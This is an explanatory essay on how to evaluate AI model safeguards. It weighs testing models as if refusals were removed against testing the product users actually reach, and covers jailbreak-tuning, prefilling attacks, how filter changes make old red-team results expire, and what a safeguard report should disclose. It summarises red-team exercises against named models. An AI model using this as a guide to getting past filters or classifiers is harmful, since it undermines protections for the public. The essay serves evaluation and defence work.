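FAR.AI argued in February 2025 that developers should evaluate every model that users can fine-tune, open or closed, as if it were the most dangerous version of itself. It wants them to test each model before and after safety training, attack it with methods including jailbreak-tuning, and assume in risk assessments that it will use its full ability to help with any request. The best argument for this is that a company that trusts its model's refusals may release a more dangerous model than it otherwise would, and when the refusals fail, the harm is larger than if the company had never relied on them.

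The opposing view is that a test should match the access real users have. For example, when the filters on Anthropic's Fable 5.1 flag a request, most of its interfaces pass the request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic says this happened consistently in its cyber tests, so a Fable 5.1 user gets roughly Opus 4.8's help. Judging Fable as though it were Mythos would mean evaluating a product the public can't use. It would also give developers no credit for good filters, and so less reason to build them.

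The two sides agree on how to test open-weight models, because real users can edit the weights. They also agree that a fine-tuning customer can remove refusals. They disagree about whether to count filters and the secrecy of the weights as protection for closed models. Filters deserve some credit, because outside testers have repeatedly failed to get past the best ones, but that credit should end when the conditions it depends on no longer hold. In its June system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, so theft of the weights or a failed filter would be serious.

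A developer of a closed model can report figures for both the product and the model with its safeguards removed, and Anthropic and OpenAI now do much of this. But the tests without safeguards mostly measure the model's ability. Neither September card reports how well the refusals survive fine-tuning, which would show what someone who stole the model could do with little effort.

### When a result expires

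A provider can change its safeguards or features at any time, and the change affects past successes and past failures differently.

| Change | An attack that worked before | A search that found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a feature or tightening a filter | May no longer work | Still counts |
| Adding a feature or loosening a filter | Probably still works | Doesn't cover the new opening |

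Earlier success rates for prefilling attacks no longer apply to Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models, because both companies withdrew prefilling. Conversely, if a provider adds memory or lets the model call a new tool, an earlier finding of "no universal jailbreak" doesn't cover attacks that use the new feature.

Anthropic added a classifier to Claude Fable 5 and loosened its biology filters within about five weeks. On 1 July, Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the new classifier blocked over 99% of attempts with the jailbreak that had prompted US export controls. On 7 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. FAR.AI's July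 finding that the API blocked every plain biology request may still hold for the most harmful requests, but the test needs repeating. In September, Anthropic said Fable 5.1 had the same biological safeguards it had deployed with Fable 5, which could mean the launch version or the looser one.

A change in policy can also change what counts as a successful attack. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search source code for vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 did not at launch, though it still blocks the same search in compiled programs. Anthropic dismissed one of Trajectory Labs' candidate breaks, in which the model had found and patched a flaw, because its policy permits that. The same answer could have counted as a break against Fable 5 at launch.

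For open weights, only the failed searches expire, because the developer can't patch released copies.

### What a report has to state

A reader can interpret a safeguard result if the report gives five facts:

- The access tier, including the type of account and any inside information, such as notice of which filter blocked a request.
- The safeguards in force, with refusal training, filters and account monitoring listed separately.
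- The attack budget, in hours, tries per request and computing, and whether the attacks adapted to the answers.
- The judge that decided what counted as harmful, its cut-off and how often it misses real successes.
- The date of the test and the exact version of the model.

Anthropic's account of the Trajectory Labs test covers much of this. The safeguards were on, the budget was about 74 hours and 6,500 requests, and success meant a working exploit. At an illustrative $200 an hour, the labour would have cost about $14,800. The result therefore supports a claim about attackers who would spend roughly that much, and a much weaker claim about a government with a full-time team. The account omits the dates of the test and what the testers could see when a filter blocked them.
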